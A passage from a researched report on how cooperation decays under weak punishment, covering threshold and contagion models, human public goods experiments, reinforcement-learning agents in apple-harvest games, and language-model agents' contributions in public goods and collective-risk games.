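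| Bell curve around 25, standard deviation 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bell curve around 25, standard deviation 15 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 46 | 92 | 100 |

In the famous example, one free-rider eventually leads everyone to stop contributing, but only one more player gives up in each round, so contributions take 50 rounds to halve. When thresholds cluster around an average of 25, the cascade either stalls almost immediately or is over in seven rounds, depending on how widely the thresholds are spread. Granovetter found that the number of people who act jumps from about six to nearly everyone when the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

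Chance can also decide the outcome. If groups of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37 per cent contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14 per cent have exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the groups end up with at most one free-rider, and an observer who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that their members were more honest.

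Thresholds can depend partly on punishment. Granovetter notes that joining a riot becomes less risky as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Suppose enforcers can take a total of 60 tokens a round, divided equally among the free-riders, and free-riding gains 12 tokens as in the standard game. A lone free-rider would lose all 60 tokens, which is easily enough to deter one person. But a sixth free-rider would lose only 10 and come out ahead, so a purely selfish player has a threshold of five. A player who also feels guilt worth 4 tokens has a threshold of seven.

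### Small mistakes can restart a stalled cascade

A gap in the thresholds protects cooperation only if players stick to their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a chance of acting too early or too late:

chance of acting = 1 / (1 + e^(*m* × (threshold − current level)))

Here *m* sets how closely people follow their thresholds, and both the threshold and the current level are percentages of the group. At *m* = 0.2, people act against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average, but much more often when the current level is just short of the threshold. In the stalled group, each of the two players with threshold 2 sees one free-rider and has a 45 per cent chance of joining anyway in any given round, so the chance that at least one of them joins is about 70 per cent.

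Macy and Evtushenko drew random groups of 100 with thresholds around 25, at Granovetter's critical spread. Without mistakes, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With mistakes, every group reached it within about 25 steps, and groups of 1,000 took about ten. Outcomes for groups of ten were still unpredictable after 100 steps. A larger population has more people who might act early by mistake, and fewer large gaps between people's thresholds for those mistakes to overcome.

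Mistakes did not always lead to total collapse. The simulated people could also change back, and when thresholds were evenly spread, participation averaged only about half. No one has measured such thresholds for players who contribute because they fear punishment. The contribution tables from Zurich also suggest that many people reduce what they give gradually, whereas in these models they stop all at once.

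### Enforcers can dwindle unnoticed

A threshold model takes players' reluctance to free-ride as given. *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1996) makes that reluctance depend on how many people are willing to punish. It models a community that shares a forest or fishery. Defectors take too much, cooperators restrain themselves, and enforcers restrain themselves and also punish every defector, at a loss to themselves. The cooperators are second-order free-riders because they benefit from the punishment without helping to carry it out.

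An enforcer earns what a cooperator earns, minus the cost of punishing each defector. When there are no defectors, the two earn the same, so people may stop being enforcers without gaining or losing anything, and without anybody noticing.

The deterrent works as long as the share of enforcers is greater than

gain from defecting / (damage from one punishment × number of possible punishers).

In the standard game, if each enforcer takes 6 tokens from a free-rider, the share of enforcers, *z*, has to be above 2/3, the same threshold as in the deterrence condition.

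| Share of enforcers, *z* | Average penalty for free-riding (tokens) | Result for the free-rider (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.0 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 14.4 | −2.4 |
| 70% | 12.6 | −0.6 |
| 60% | 10.8 | +1.2 |
| 40% | 7.2 | +4.8 |
| 0% | 0 | +12.0 |

Chance alone could move a population down this table, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 90 per cent of players are enforcers, nobody free-rides, and every player copies the type of a randomly chosen player each round. After 50 rounds, the share of enforcers in a population of 100 will typically have moved up or down by about 19 percentage points, and a fall of that size could bring it close to the danger line. In a population of 10,000, the typical change is only about 2 points. Random drift is therefore mostly a danger for small populations. A large one would need a cause that affects many players at once, such as a rise in the payoff that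 enforcers give up to punish.

When 80 per cent of the population are enforcers (*z* = 80 per cent), about 10 per cent of free-riders will find at most one enforcer among the other three players and make a profit. Another 38 per cent will find two and break even. The first free-rider in a group may therefore profit even when there are enough enforcers in the population to make free-riding a loss on average.

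The outcome depends on how players learn. Sethi and Somanathan assume that types with above-average earnings spread at a rate proportional to their advantage. With *z* well above the line, free-riders lose money and disappear before the enforcers have paid much to punish them. With *z* at 60 per cent, free-riders are ahead by 1.2 tokens, a tenth of the 12 they would gain without any enforcers, so free-riding spreads slowly at first. But enforcers pay to punish a growing number of people, so they earn less than everybody else. Their share shrinks, which makes free-riding even more profitable. In this model, a "rapid and catastrophic breakdown" follows once the population leaves the safe range.

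Occasional free-riding also gradually weakens an effective deterrent, because each case reduces the enforcers' payoff but not the cooperators'. In the model, cooperation eventually fails if all newcomers are defectors, but it can last if enough of them are enforcers. In one example with ten users, where newcomers were equally likely to be of each type, the community settled at about 56 per cent cooperators, 44 per cent enforcers and less than 1 per cent defectors. That share of enforcers would be too low in the standard game, but it was enough here because punishment did more damage relative to the gain from defecting.

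Cooperation collapses much more easily than it recovers. Universal defection is always stable in the model, because a lone enforcer takes a loss to punish a whole community and barely hurts any of its members. A temporary shock, such as a few years of high timber prices, can therefore end cooperation permanently.

Sethi and Somanathan illustrate this with the forests of Kumaun in northern India, where village customs limited how much people took. The colonial government seized large areas between 1911 and 1917, and after protests and fires it opened the less valuable oak forests to all residents in 1925. Over the next five years, villagers cut down trees at an unprecedented rate. The case shows how fast people can deplete a shared resource once local sanctions lose their force. But the government removed those sanctions openly and by law, so the case is not evidence that enforcers had dwindled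 unnoticed.

The model may also exaggerate the danger of drift among people. It assumes that willingness to punish is a habit people copy from one another. But anger drives much of the punishment in experiments, and it could return as soon as somebody free-rides, although nobody could tell beforehand whether it would.

### Defection that passes from partner to partner

In some situations, players don't have to pay to punish a defector because they can stop cooperating. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. With a fixed partner, defecting can bring immediate retaliation, but if partners change every round, the victim may never meet the defector again.

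Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if players know only what has happened to them personally. A player who meets a defector starts defecting against everybody, their partners do the same, and defection eventually spreads back to the player who started it. Patient players cooperate to avoid setting this off. A player deciding whether to defect has to consider what they can expect to earn once defection starts spreading, and Camera and Gioffré (2013) derived formulas for this in *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*.

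The spread of defection is then the punishment, and it harms the innocent as well as the guilty. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that these arrangements need not be so fragile that a single mistake ruins the community, and that they can remain nearly efficient with small amounts of noise. For this to work, players must be able to return to cooperation after a mistake.

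The risk of setting off a spread of defection deters a player only if defection would not spread anyway. If a few players always defect, everyone else will sooner or later meet someone who has started defecting in response, and cooperating cannot prevent this. A player who realises this has little reason to keep cooperating.

### How fast contagion spreads

The speed of contagion follows from a short derivation. Let *x* be the share of players who defect, and suppose that each player meets one random partner per round. A cooperator meets a defector with probability *x*, and then starts defecting with probability *β*, the conversion rate. Since a share 1 − *x* still cooperates, the share of defectors grows by

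*β* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

per round. Growth is slow at first because there are few defectors, fastest when half the players defect, and slow again when few cooperators are left. The result is an S-shaped curve, which mathematicians call logistic. If the change happens continuously, the ratio of defectors to cooperators is multiplied by *e*^*β* every round. The population reaches the halfway point when that ratio is 1, so starting from a share *x*₀ this takes

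ln((1 − *x*₀) / *x*₀) / *β* rounds.

With one defector in 1,000, the ratio of defectors to cooperators starts at 1 to 999. The natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so half the population is defecting after about 6.9/*β* rounds. The spread takes slightly longer if it happens in whole rounds, because a new defector cannot convert anyone until the next round.

| Conversion rate, *β* | Rounds to half, by formula | Rounds to half, counted one by one |
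|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 10 |
| 50% | 14 | 17 |
| 20% | 35 | 38 |
| 10% | 69 | 72 |
| 1% | 691 | 694 |

Population size matters little. One defector in a million needs 13.8/*β* rounds, only twice as many as one in 1,000. The conversion rate matters far more, and it depends partly on how firmly players believe in the threat of punishment. In the belief-updating example, one unpunished case was enough to convert a player who was 90 per cent sure that enforcement was real, but not one who was 99 per cent sure.

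Free-riding spreads faster in larger groups. In a public goods game with four players, three others see each free-rider instead of one. If all three stop contributing and the groups are then reshuffled, one free-rider becomes four, then 16, then about 64, and more than half of 1,000 players are free-riding after five rounds.

### When the spread dies out

The logistic formula assumes that players mix at random, that everyone is equally easy to convert to free-riding, and that nobody goes back to cooperating. If any of these assumptions is false, free-riding can spread more slowly or stop spreading.

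Suppose defectors return to cooperation with probability *ρ* per round, perhaps because someone punishes them. Defection then grows from a small start only if the conversion rate *β* is greater than *ρ*. At a conversion rate of 20 per cent and a return rate of 30 per cent, it dies out. At a return rate of 5 per cent, it spreads but levels off when 75 per cent of players are defecting. Even at that lower return rate, a contagion started by a single defector has roughly a one-in-four chance (*ρ*/*β*) of dying out early, because the first few defectors may return to cooperation before converting anybody else.

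Some players may never defect. If their share is *s*, the effective conversion rate early on falls from *β* to *β* × (1 − *s*), and at least that share keeps cooperating. With a conversion rate of 20 per cent and a return rate of 15 per cent, defection would spread if every player might defect. If 40 per cent never defect, the effective conversion rate falls to 12 per cent, below the return rate, and defection dies out.

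Players may also need to meet more than one free-rider before they stop cooperating. If each must meet two in the same round, a lone free-rider converts nobody, however long the game lasts. The spread fails for the same reason when no player has a threshold of 1.

People's measured reactions are weaker than full conversion. Fischbacher and Gächter's equations for the Zurich students imply that each token one player withholds in a single round directly leads the others to withhold about 0.74 tokens in total over the following rounds. Those withheld tokens lead to more withholding in turn, but the effect fades because 0.74 is below 1. Including these later effects, a player who withholds 20 tokens once would cause the others to withhold about 57 more.

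A permanent free-rider does more damage, but the same equations still do not produce a collapse. One such player in a reshuffled population of 1,000 would eventually lower the others' contributions by about 57 tokens a round in total, or less than 0.06 tokens each. Contributions would decline anyway, and the lone free-rider would cause very little of that decline. This calculation ignores the limits of 0 and 20 tokens and applies to players who faced no punishment. People who contributed only because they feared punishment could react much more sharply on learning that free-riders go unpunished. A single free-rider can tip a large population only if many players are close to the point where they would stop contributing altogether.

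### Do real groups tip?

Experiments have confirmed tipping points among people, though mostly for conventions. In 2018, Damon Centola and his colleagues had people in groups of 20 to 30 meet in pairs online, look at a picture of a face and try to choose the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a committed minority who always used a different one. Minorities of about 25 per cent or more overturned the established name, while smaller ones failed. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) puts most estimates of the critical share at 20 to 30 per cent.

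Limited memory is one explanation for why a quarter is enough, even though a person who wants to match a random partner should prefer the new name only when more than half of the others use it. Suppose people use whichever name they heard most often in their last five meetings. If 10 per cent of the population uses the new name, fewer than 1 per cent of people will have heard it in at least three of those five. At 25 per cent, about 10 per cent of people will have, and when they switch, others become more likely to hear it too. If everyone's memory is refreshed between steps, use of the new name rises from 25 to 33, 40, 49 and then 61 per cent of the population. Starting from a committed 10 per cent, it stalls at 11 per cent.

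The critical share can also depend on how long one waits, so a population that looks stable after 50 rounds may still switch later. In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, people adopted whichever behaviour was more common among their neighbours, while members of a committed minority moved around the network. In many versions the entire population eventually switched, and the minority's mobility had the largest effect on how soon.

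In 2021, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler tested whether researchers can predict tipping. In their laboratory societies, people's preferences gradually shifted away from an established behaviour, but anyone who abandoned it too early faced a penalty for being different. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a society would abandon the behaviour in 96 per cent of cases. Many societies remained stuck with the behaviour after it had become harmful. This happened even when members could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high.

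This strongly supports the logic of thresholds, but under favourable conditions, since the researchers controlled the payoffs that produced the thresholds. When people cooperate because they fear punishment, an outsider usually cannot tell who would stop contributing, or how many free-riders they would have to see first. Granovetter's two groups of 100 differ in only one person's threshold, and even a good survey could miss that difference.

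### Changing a convention is not like ending a contribution

Cooperation is not necessarily safe when the share of free-riders is below the critical share of a quarter. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes conventions as choices between equivalent options, such as which side of the pavement to walk on, where people benefit from doing what others do. Norms are similar, but groups often enforce them by punishing people or threatening to.

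Nobody has a selfish reason to be the first to abandon a convention. If everyone else uses the old name for something, a person who uses a new one never matches them. In the standard public goods game, however, a player earns more by free-riding whatever the others do. Without effective punishment, a selfish player doesn't need to wait for a critical mass of free-riders, so free-riding may spread from a much smaller beginning than a new name does.

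Restoring cooperation is harder for the same reason. A committed minority can restore an old convention by making it likely enough that people will meet someone who uses it. Committed contributors raise everyone's earnings, but a selfish player still loses 12 tokens by joining them. The number of contributors affects what the next player does only if they also punish free-riders or if others want to match their generosity.

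Punishment makes contributing at one's own expense more like following a convention. While there are enough enforcers, a lone free-rider ends up worse off. Free-riding becomes profitable only once there are too many free-riders to punish or too few people willing to punish them. This is why a deterrent can hold for a long time and then fail quickly. Ye and Zino describe a similar pattern in footbinding, which persisted in rural China for centuries despite official attempts to end it, then disappeared in northern and central regions within about 30 years. Families had feared that daughters with unbound feet would be less likely to marry, and that penalty depended on how many others still followed the custom.

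### People who refuse to defect first

The best evidence that human cooperation can resist unraveling comes from an experiment that Andrew Mao and three colleagues reported in 2017. Over 20 consecutive weekdays, 94 people played up to 400 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each. Everybody knew which round was last, so selfish players who reasoned backward from it would have defected from the start.

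For several days cooperation seemed to be unraveling, with the first defection coming earlier and earlier in each game. After about a week the process stopped. Roughly 40 per cent of the players kept avoiding early defection, even though it cost them a considerable amount. Their presence also gave selfish players a reason to wait, because defecting in the fifth round against a partner willing to cooperate until the end meant losing several rounds of mutual cooperation. Using a standard learning model, Mao and his colleagues predicted that a large enough minority of these cooperators could stop the unraveling permanently, even if all the other players were selfish.

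A researcher who ran only a few short sessions and projected the early decline forward would have wrongly predicted a collapse. But steadfast players have an advantage in pairs, because in a prisoner's dilemma they can stop cooperating with a defector without hurting anyone else. In a public goods game with four players, a player who contributes less to hurt a free-rider also hurts the two who still give, and a player who keeps contributing keeps the free-rider's income high. Steadfast contributors can slow the decline in these groups, but they don't make free-riding unprofitable unless some of them also punish.

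## What do learning agents do when nothing stops free-riding?

Unlike most people in the experiments described so far, an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning starts with no willingness to cooperate. It acts at random at first, and any cooperation it later shows comes from the rewards it has received. When free-riding goes unpunished, such agents usually learn to free-ride. Giving them a way to punish one another often changes little, because they also have to learn to punish, and a selfish agent usually loses more reward by punishing than it gains.

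### How rewards turn into behaviour

In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. After every action, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The learning rate, *α*, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result, and the discount factor, *γ*, sets how much weight future rewards get. Suppose an agent in the token game considers only the current round (*γ* = 0) and values contributing at 30 tokens, then contributes and earns 32. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate rises to 30.2.

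The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random, which researchers call exploration. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, lowered the share of random actions from 100 to 10 per cent during training. Once an agent has settled on contributing, it tests a threat of punishment only when it explores.

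In games with too many situations to list, a deep Q-network uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Actor-critic methods instead adjust the probability of each action directly, raising it when the result is better than expected. With either method, the agents often learn independently, each treating the others as part of its surroundings. Retaliation changes such an agent's behaviour only by lowering its rewards, because the agent doesn't reason that the others might retaliate.

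### From tokens to apples

In the token game, a player free-rides by choosing a low number. Leibo and colleagues argued that in real dilemmas, cooperating involves a whole course of action, which agents have to learn to carry out while they learn whether it benefits them. They call games that work this way sequential social dilemmas. The agents typically move around a small grid, see only the squares near them, and collect apples worth 1 point each.

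*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, agents pick from a shared supply of apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby. A spot with three apples close to it is ten times as likely to produce a new one at each step as a spot with one, and a patch that agents have picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste builds up constantly in the river, and an agent that leaves the field to clean it gets no reward for the work. Each episode starts with the river so dirty that no apples grow.

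Selfish behaviour in both games brings an immediate reward and does its damage later. Unlike a player in the token game, an agent in Harvest that takes the last apple in a patch has to connect that action with a shortage that may come hundreds of steps afterwards.

### The early experiments

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. In their Gathering game, an agent could temporarily remove a rival by hitting it twice with a beam. Using the beam was the uncooperative act, since it left the shooter with all the apples, rather than a punishment for free-riding. Agents used it more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and where beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

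Agents with larger neural networks also used the beam more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a hunting game, where cooperating was the harder skill, larger networks made agents more cooperative. How soon agents defect therefore depends partly on how hard defection is to carry out, though this difficulty hardly matters in the token game.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) reports a collapse in the middle of training in a game much like Harvest. Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. Then the agents began to strip the map in every episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start, when they had moved at random. The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500.

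The agents spared the apples at first only because they were bad at finding them, and the harvest collapsed once they became good at it. They had never been cooperating, even though the decline looks like unraveling. The closest human parallel is a player who contributes out of confusion and stops after learning what pays. An agent playing alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the delay between harvesting and its consequences does not fully explain the collapse.

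Agents could tag each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps, and they increasingly used it to keep rivals away from the apples. The apples grew back because fewer agents were harvesting at once, not because agents had returned to restraint. In a comparison without the beam, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

Hughes and colleagues let each of their five agents punish another by firing a beam that took 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from the target. Standard actor-critic agents still failed to cooperate in either game. A likely reason is second-order free-riding, where agents leave the punishing to others, which is even more tempting when the benefits of punishing come later.

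The researchers then changed what the agents found rewarding. Some received a penalty for falling behind the others, a crude form of envy, and some for being ahead, a crude form of guilt. With five agents, the envy penalty is

5 × (total number of points by which others are ahead) / 4.

If one rival has recently earned 4 points more than the agent and the other three have earned the same as the agent, its subjective reward falls by 5 points. Giving up 1 point to fine the rival then becomes worthwhile.

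In Harvest, one envious agent out of five was enough to stop the over-harvesting, although the fines used up much of the gain. Policing did not develop when the researchers delayed the envy signal so it no longer coincided with the over-harvesting. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where fining an idle agent does little to teach it to clean. Guilt worked better there. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river, but when only a few agents were guilty, the selfish ones could easily exploit them.

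### Teaching agents to punish

If agents avoid punishing because they lose points by doing it, rewarding them for it should help. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested this with populations of five deep Q-learning agents. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and could punish after each round. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target, but an agent that punished a defector received a reward. The reward was 7 points in one scheme and 12 in the other, so punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3 points or a net gain of 2.

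The researchers tried six versions, which differed in whether agents could punish their own partners, outsiders or both, and whether they could choose partners. Cooperation failed in all six when punishers lost 3 points overall, and became established in all six when they gained 2. Punishing a defector also improved an agent's reputation, and in half the versions agents could choose partners by reputation, but the better reputation did not make up for losing 3 points.

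Even with the larger reward, agents that could punish only their own partners often punished cooperators at first, and cooperation did not rise sharply until about episode 350, or some 3,500 rounds. As defectors became rare, these agents had fewer chances to earn the reward, and by episode 475 they punished less than those in any other version. When they also could not choose their partners, cooperation later went through small cycles in which free-riding gradually returned, punishment increased, and cooperation recovered.

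In Sethi and Somanathan's model, enforcers dwindle because punishing always leaves them worse off than other cooperators. With Dasgupta and Musolesi's reward, by contrast, punishers earn more when there is more free-riding. But someone has to provide the 12 points, and in these simulations the environment provided them and determined which punishments were just.

In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues studied how 12 berry-collecting agents learned whom to punish. According to Dasgupta and Musolesi's summary, the agents punished the innocent less often when the environment also contained "silly rules", which benefited nobody. The extra rules seem to help agents learn what punishment is for. However, the berries were abundant, so no agent had to choose between its own interest and the group's.

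*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that work out the rules themselves. Each agent sees every punishment in the population and uses this record to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. Each also has a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes. Shared norms emerged in populations containing these agents. Because they all learn from the same public record, they would all observe a halt in punishment at the same time.

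*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also builds in the decision to punish. Each agent first trains a predictor to recognise which actions by others would most reduce its own reward. The agent then punishes those actions, more severely when the predictor rates them as more harmful. It punishes another agent less often if earlier punishment has not reduced that agent's defections.

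The first test was a public goods game with five agents, each of which could contribute 1 token to a pot that tripled. A contributed token returned 0.6 to its owner, so free-riding gained 0.4. Agents cooperated fully when each of the four others could take at least 0.3 tokens from a free-rider, even at the highest price of punishing tested. At 0.2 tokens, they did so only when punishing was fairly cheap. Four punishers taking 0.2 each would remove 0.8 tokens, twice the gain from free-riding, so the deterrence condition held even when agents did not fully cooperate. Agents that learn by trial and error may need a larger penalty than the condition requires.

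In four multi-step games, agents trained by most of the seven other methods failed to cooperate, even though they too could punish. Agents trained by one of those methods punished every action in a coin-collecting game and never learned to collect coins. The table shows how the group's total reward, averaged over five runs, changed when Tang and colleagues disabled parts of their own method.

| Version of the method | Coin collecting | Snow clearing | Stag hunting | Foraging |
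|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained predictor | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Never reduces its chance of punishing | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Punishment was almost useless when agents could not tell whom to punish, much as antisocial punishment undermines cooperation among people. Punishing less after punishment had failed made no real difference here, because all the agents learned to avoid punishment. It did save the punisher money against opponents programmed to always defect.

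That saving could be dangerous in a population that relies on deterrence. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, an agent whose punishment failed in three of four past periods has only a 25 per cent chance of punishing in the next. A persistent free-rider can therefore make punishment too unlikely to deter anyone. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether selfish agents would choose to punish, because a formula makes that choice for them.

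### Switching punishment off

In all these experiments, punishment was either available throughout training or missing from the start. Tests that remove it after agents have come to cooperate seem to be rare. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran one in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* to check that their simulation behaved as expected. The paper is mainly about language models, but the agents in this test follow fixed rules and imitate one another, without using language models or deep learning.

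Ten agents fish from a shared lake. In each step, an agent fishes with a certain effort and may inspect one other agent at random. If that agent has caught more than the group's limit, the inspector may punish it, which takes 10 points from the target, or 14 in a second version, and costs the inspector nothing. The agents also compare themselves with one another and may copy a peer's strategy, with probability

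1 / (1 + e^(−*δ* × (peer's payoff − own payoff))).

Here *δ* sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. An agent copies a peer with an equal payoff half the time and one with a higher payoff more often. While punishment lasts, agents can lose points for over-fishing, which makes others less likely to copy them. After punishment ends, over-fishers keep everything they catch, and their habits spread.

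When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation declined rapidly and the fish ran out faster than in runs where punishment continued. They averaged 100 runs for each penalty.

In one respect, this case is closer to an empty threat than the human experiments in which organisers announced that punishment was over. Nobody tells these agents anything, and over-fishing spreads because some of them go unpunished and prosper. But the agents have no expectations about punishment, so they never held a false belief for experience to correct. Gupta and colleagues also chose settings near the point where cooperation collapses, so that changes in punishment would have a clear effect. In a population further from that point, cooperation might decline more slowly or not at all.

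### Decline or tipping point?

A rapid fall in cooperation does not prove that a population has passed a tipping point. To show that, researchers would have to weaken punishment in small steps and find a level at which a slight further reduction brings cooperation down. They could then restore the earlier level of punishment and see whether cooperation stays low. Gupta and colleagues removed all punishment at once and did not bring it back. Their averages could also hide sudden collapses, because the average would fall gradually even if cooperation vanished in a single step in every run, but at a different time in each.

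The harvest in Perolat and colleagues' study fell suddenly, partly because bare patches cannot regrow, but the agents later recovered without outside help. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a language model's contributions without punishment dropped from 81 to 31 per cent between two stages of training, then partly recovered.

The best evidence for a true tipping point comes from *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), which reports simulations of reinforcement-learning agents playing the prisoner's dilemma. When punishers gave up little of their own payoff, cooperation rose smoothly as punishment became harsher. When they gave up more, the transition was of a different type. The paper extrapolates that if punishers had to give up a very large amount, almost everyone would defect until punishment reached a critical strength, and after that almost everyone would cooperate.

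The simulations also showed hysteresis, meaning that the level of cooperation at a given cost of punishing depended on whether the cost had been rising or falling. Cooperation may therefore not recover when the cost returns to its old level. So learning agents can probably tip into free-riding when punishing becomes too costly, but none of these studies shows that a single unpunished free-rider, or a few missing enforcers, can tip a population of deep-learning agents.

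### How many unpunished tries does it take?

A calculation for the standard token game shows how a learning agent could discover that a threat is empty. Suppose the agent has learned that free-riding brings 26 tokens after punishment, while contributing brings 32. It therefore values free-riding at −6 relative to contributing. Then the others stop punishing but continue to contribute, so free-riding now pays 44 tokens, or +12. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unpunished try moves the estimate a tenth of the way from its current level towards +12:

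−6 → −4.2 → −2.6 → −1.1 → +0.2

The agent prefers free-riding after trying it four times. Until then, it free-rides only when it explores. If it explores in 5 per cent of rounds by picking at random between contributing and free-riding, it tries free-riding about once in 40 rounds, so four tries take about 160 rounds.

If 100 agents pool their experience, for example by sharing one neural network, they make about 2.5 tries per round together. They reach four tries in about two rounds, and then all of them prefer free-riding. Hughes and colleagues' training method pooled experience similarly, with 24 copies of each agent playing separate games at the same time. At the same rate of exploration, 24 copies would need about seven rounds to reach four tries.

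In general, the number of tries needed is the smallest *n* for which (1 − *α*)^*n* is below two-thirds.

| Learning rate, *α* | Unpunished tries needed | Rounds for one agent | Rounds for 100 agents that pool experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 160 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 1,640 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 406 | 16,240 | 162 |

Agents that learn separately can still affect one another. In a population of 100, the first agent to try free-riding four times would probably do so after only about 30 rounds. Once it free-rides permanently, each contributor in its group earns 24 tokens instead of 32. After 14 such rounds, a contributor's estimate for contributing drops below 26, its outdated estimate for free-riding. It then starts to free-ride without ever having tested the threat of punishment. If the other two contributors continue to contribute, it earns 36 tokens and has good reason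 to keep free-riding. If all three contributors switch in the same round, each earns only 20 and may go back to contributing for a while.

Deep Q-learning agents could take longer than the table suggests, because they train on samples of stored experience. Leibo and colleagues' agents normally stored 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes. An agent with such a memory would keep learning from old, punished attempts at free-riding until newer experience replaced them.

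### Agents that have stopped learning

A frozen agent's learning rate is effectively zero, so it would still value free-riding at −6 after a thousand unpunished tries. If developers train a population under real punishment and then freeze it, the agents may keep contributing long after no enforcers remain.

A frozen agent can react only to what it observes. When Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could punish only their partners, they chose whether to cooperate or defect based on their own last move and their partner's. A frozen copy could not detect that punishment had stopped, because it does not observe punishment. But if it had learned to defect after a partner's defection, it would do so in the next round, without exploration or further training. Defection could then spread faster through a frozen population than through one that was still learning.

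## Do language-model agents decay, punish and recover as people do?

In each round of a public goods game, a program sends a language-model agent a prompt with the rules and a record of earlier rounds, and takes the agent's contribution from its reply. Researchers usually don't update the model during the game, so apart from chance, an agent behaves differently from one round to the next only because its prompt has changed. Some agents cut their contributions about as fast as people do, while others keep them level or raise them. Many use punishment poorly. But some that free-ride when left alone contribute almost everything once they can talk to each other.

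### Contributions that do not fall

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in the standard four-player game over ten rounds. Teo ran 360 versions of the experiment, covering six model sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and varying settings such as the prompt wording and the randomness of the replies.

The human benchmark was the St. Gallen students in Herrmann and colleagues' study, whose contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round without punishment. The agents' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size. They fell in only a few versions, by at most 0.63 tokens a round, and all of these used the 3-billion-parameter model and a prompt that called the other players rivals.

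The agents still took one another's contributions into account. Teo also asked them what they would give if the others gave a stated average, similar to the tables the Zurich students filled in. For each extra token from the others, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, roughly the range Teo cites for human conditional cooperators. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more.

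Teo concludes that the agents settle on a level of contribution and do not revise it as the game goes on. But contributions could also stay flat if the agents responded to every round. Suppose each agent gives 4 tokens when the others give nothing, and 0.6 more for each token of the others' average. If everyone starts by giving 10 tokens, contributions stay at 10, because 4 + 6 = 10. If everyone starts at 6, contributions rise. The average Zurich table started at about 1 token and rose by 0.425 for each token of the others' average, so contributions that followed it would fall to less than 2 tokens. Teo tabulates the slopes but not the starting points, so the results fit both explanations.

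Newer models also tend to hold their contributions steady, although the evidence comes from a different game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five production models of a kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. They keep their remaining money if the pool reaches 120 units; otherwise, there is a known probability that a catastrophe destroys it all. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

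The table shows the average total contribution per agent, out of 40 units. In the first three columns, each agent played with copies of itself.

| Model | Catastrophe possible | No risk of catastrophe | No risk, and told that only its own payoff matters | Five partners who never contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.8 |
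| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 29.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 |

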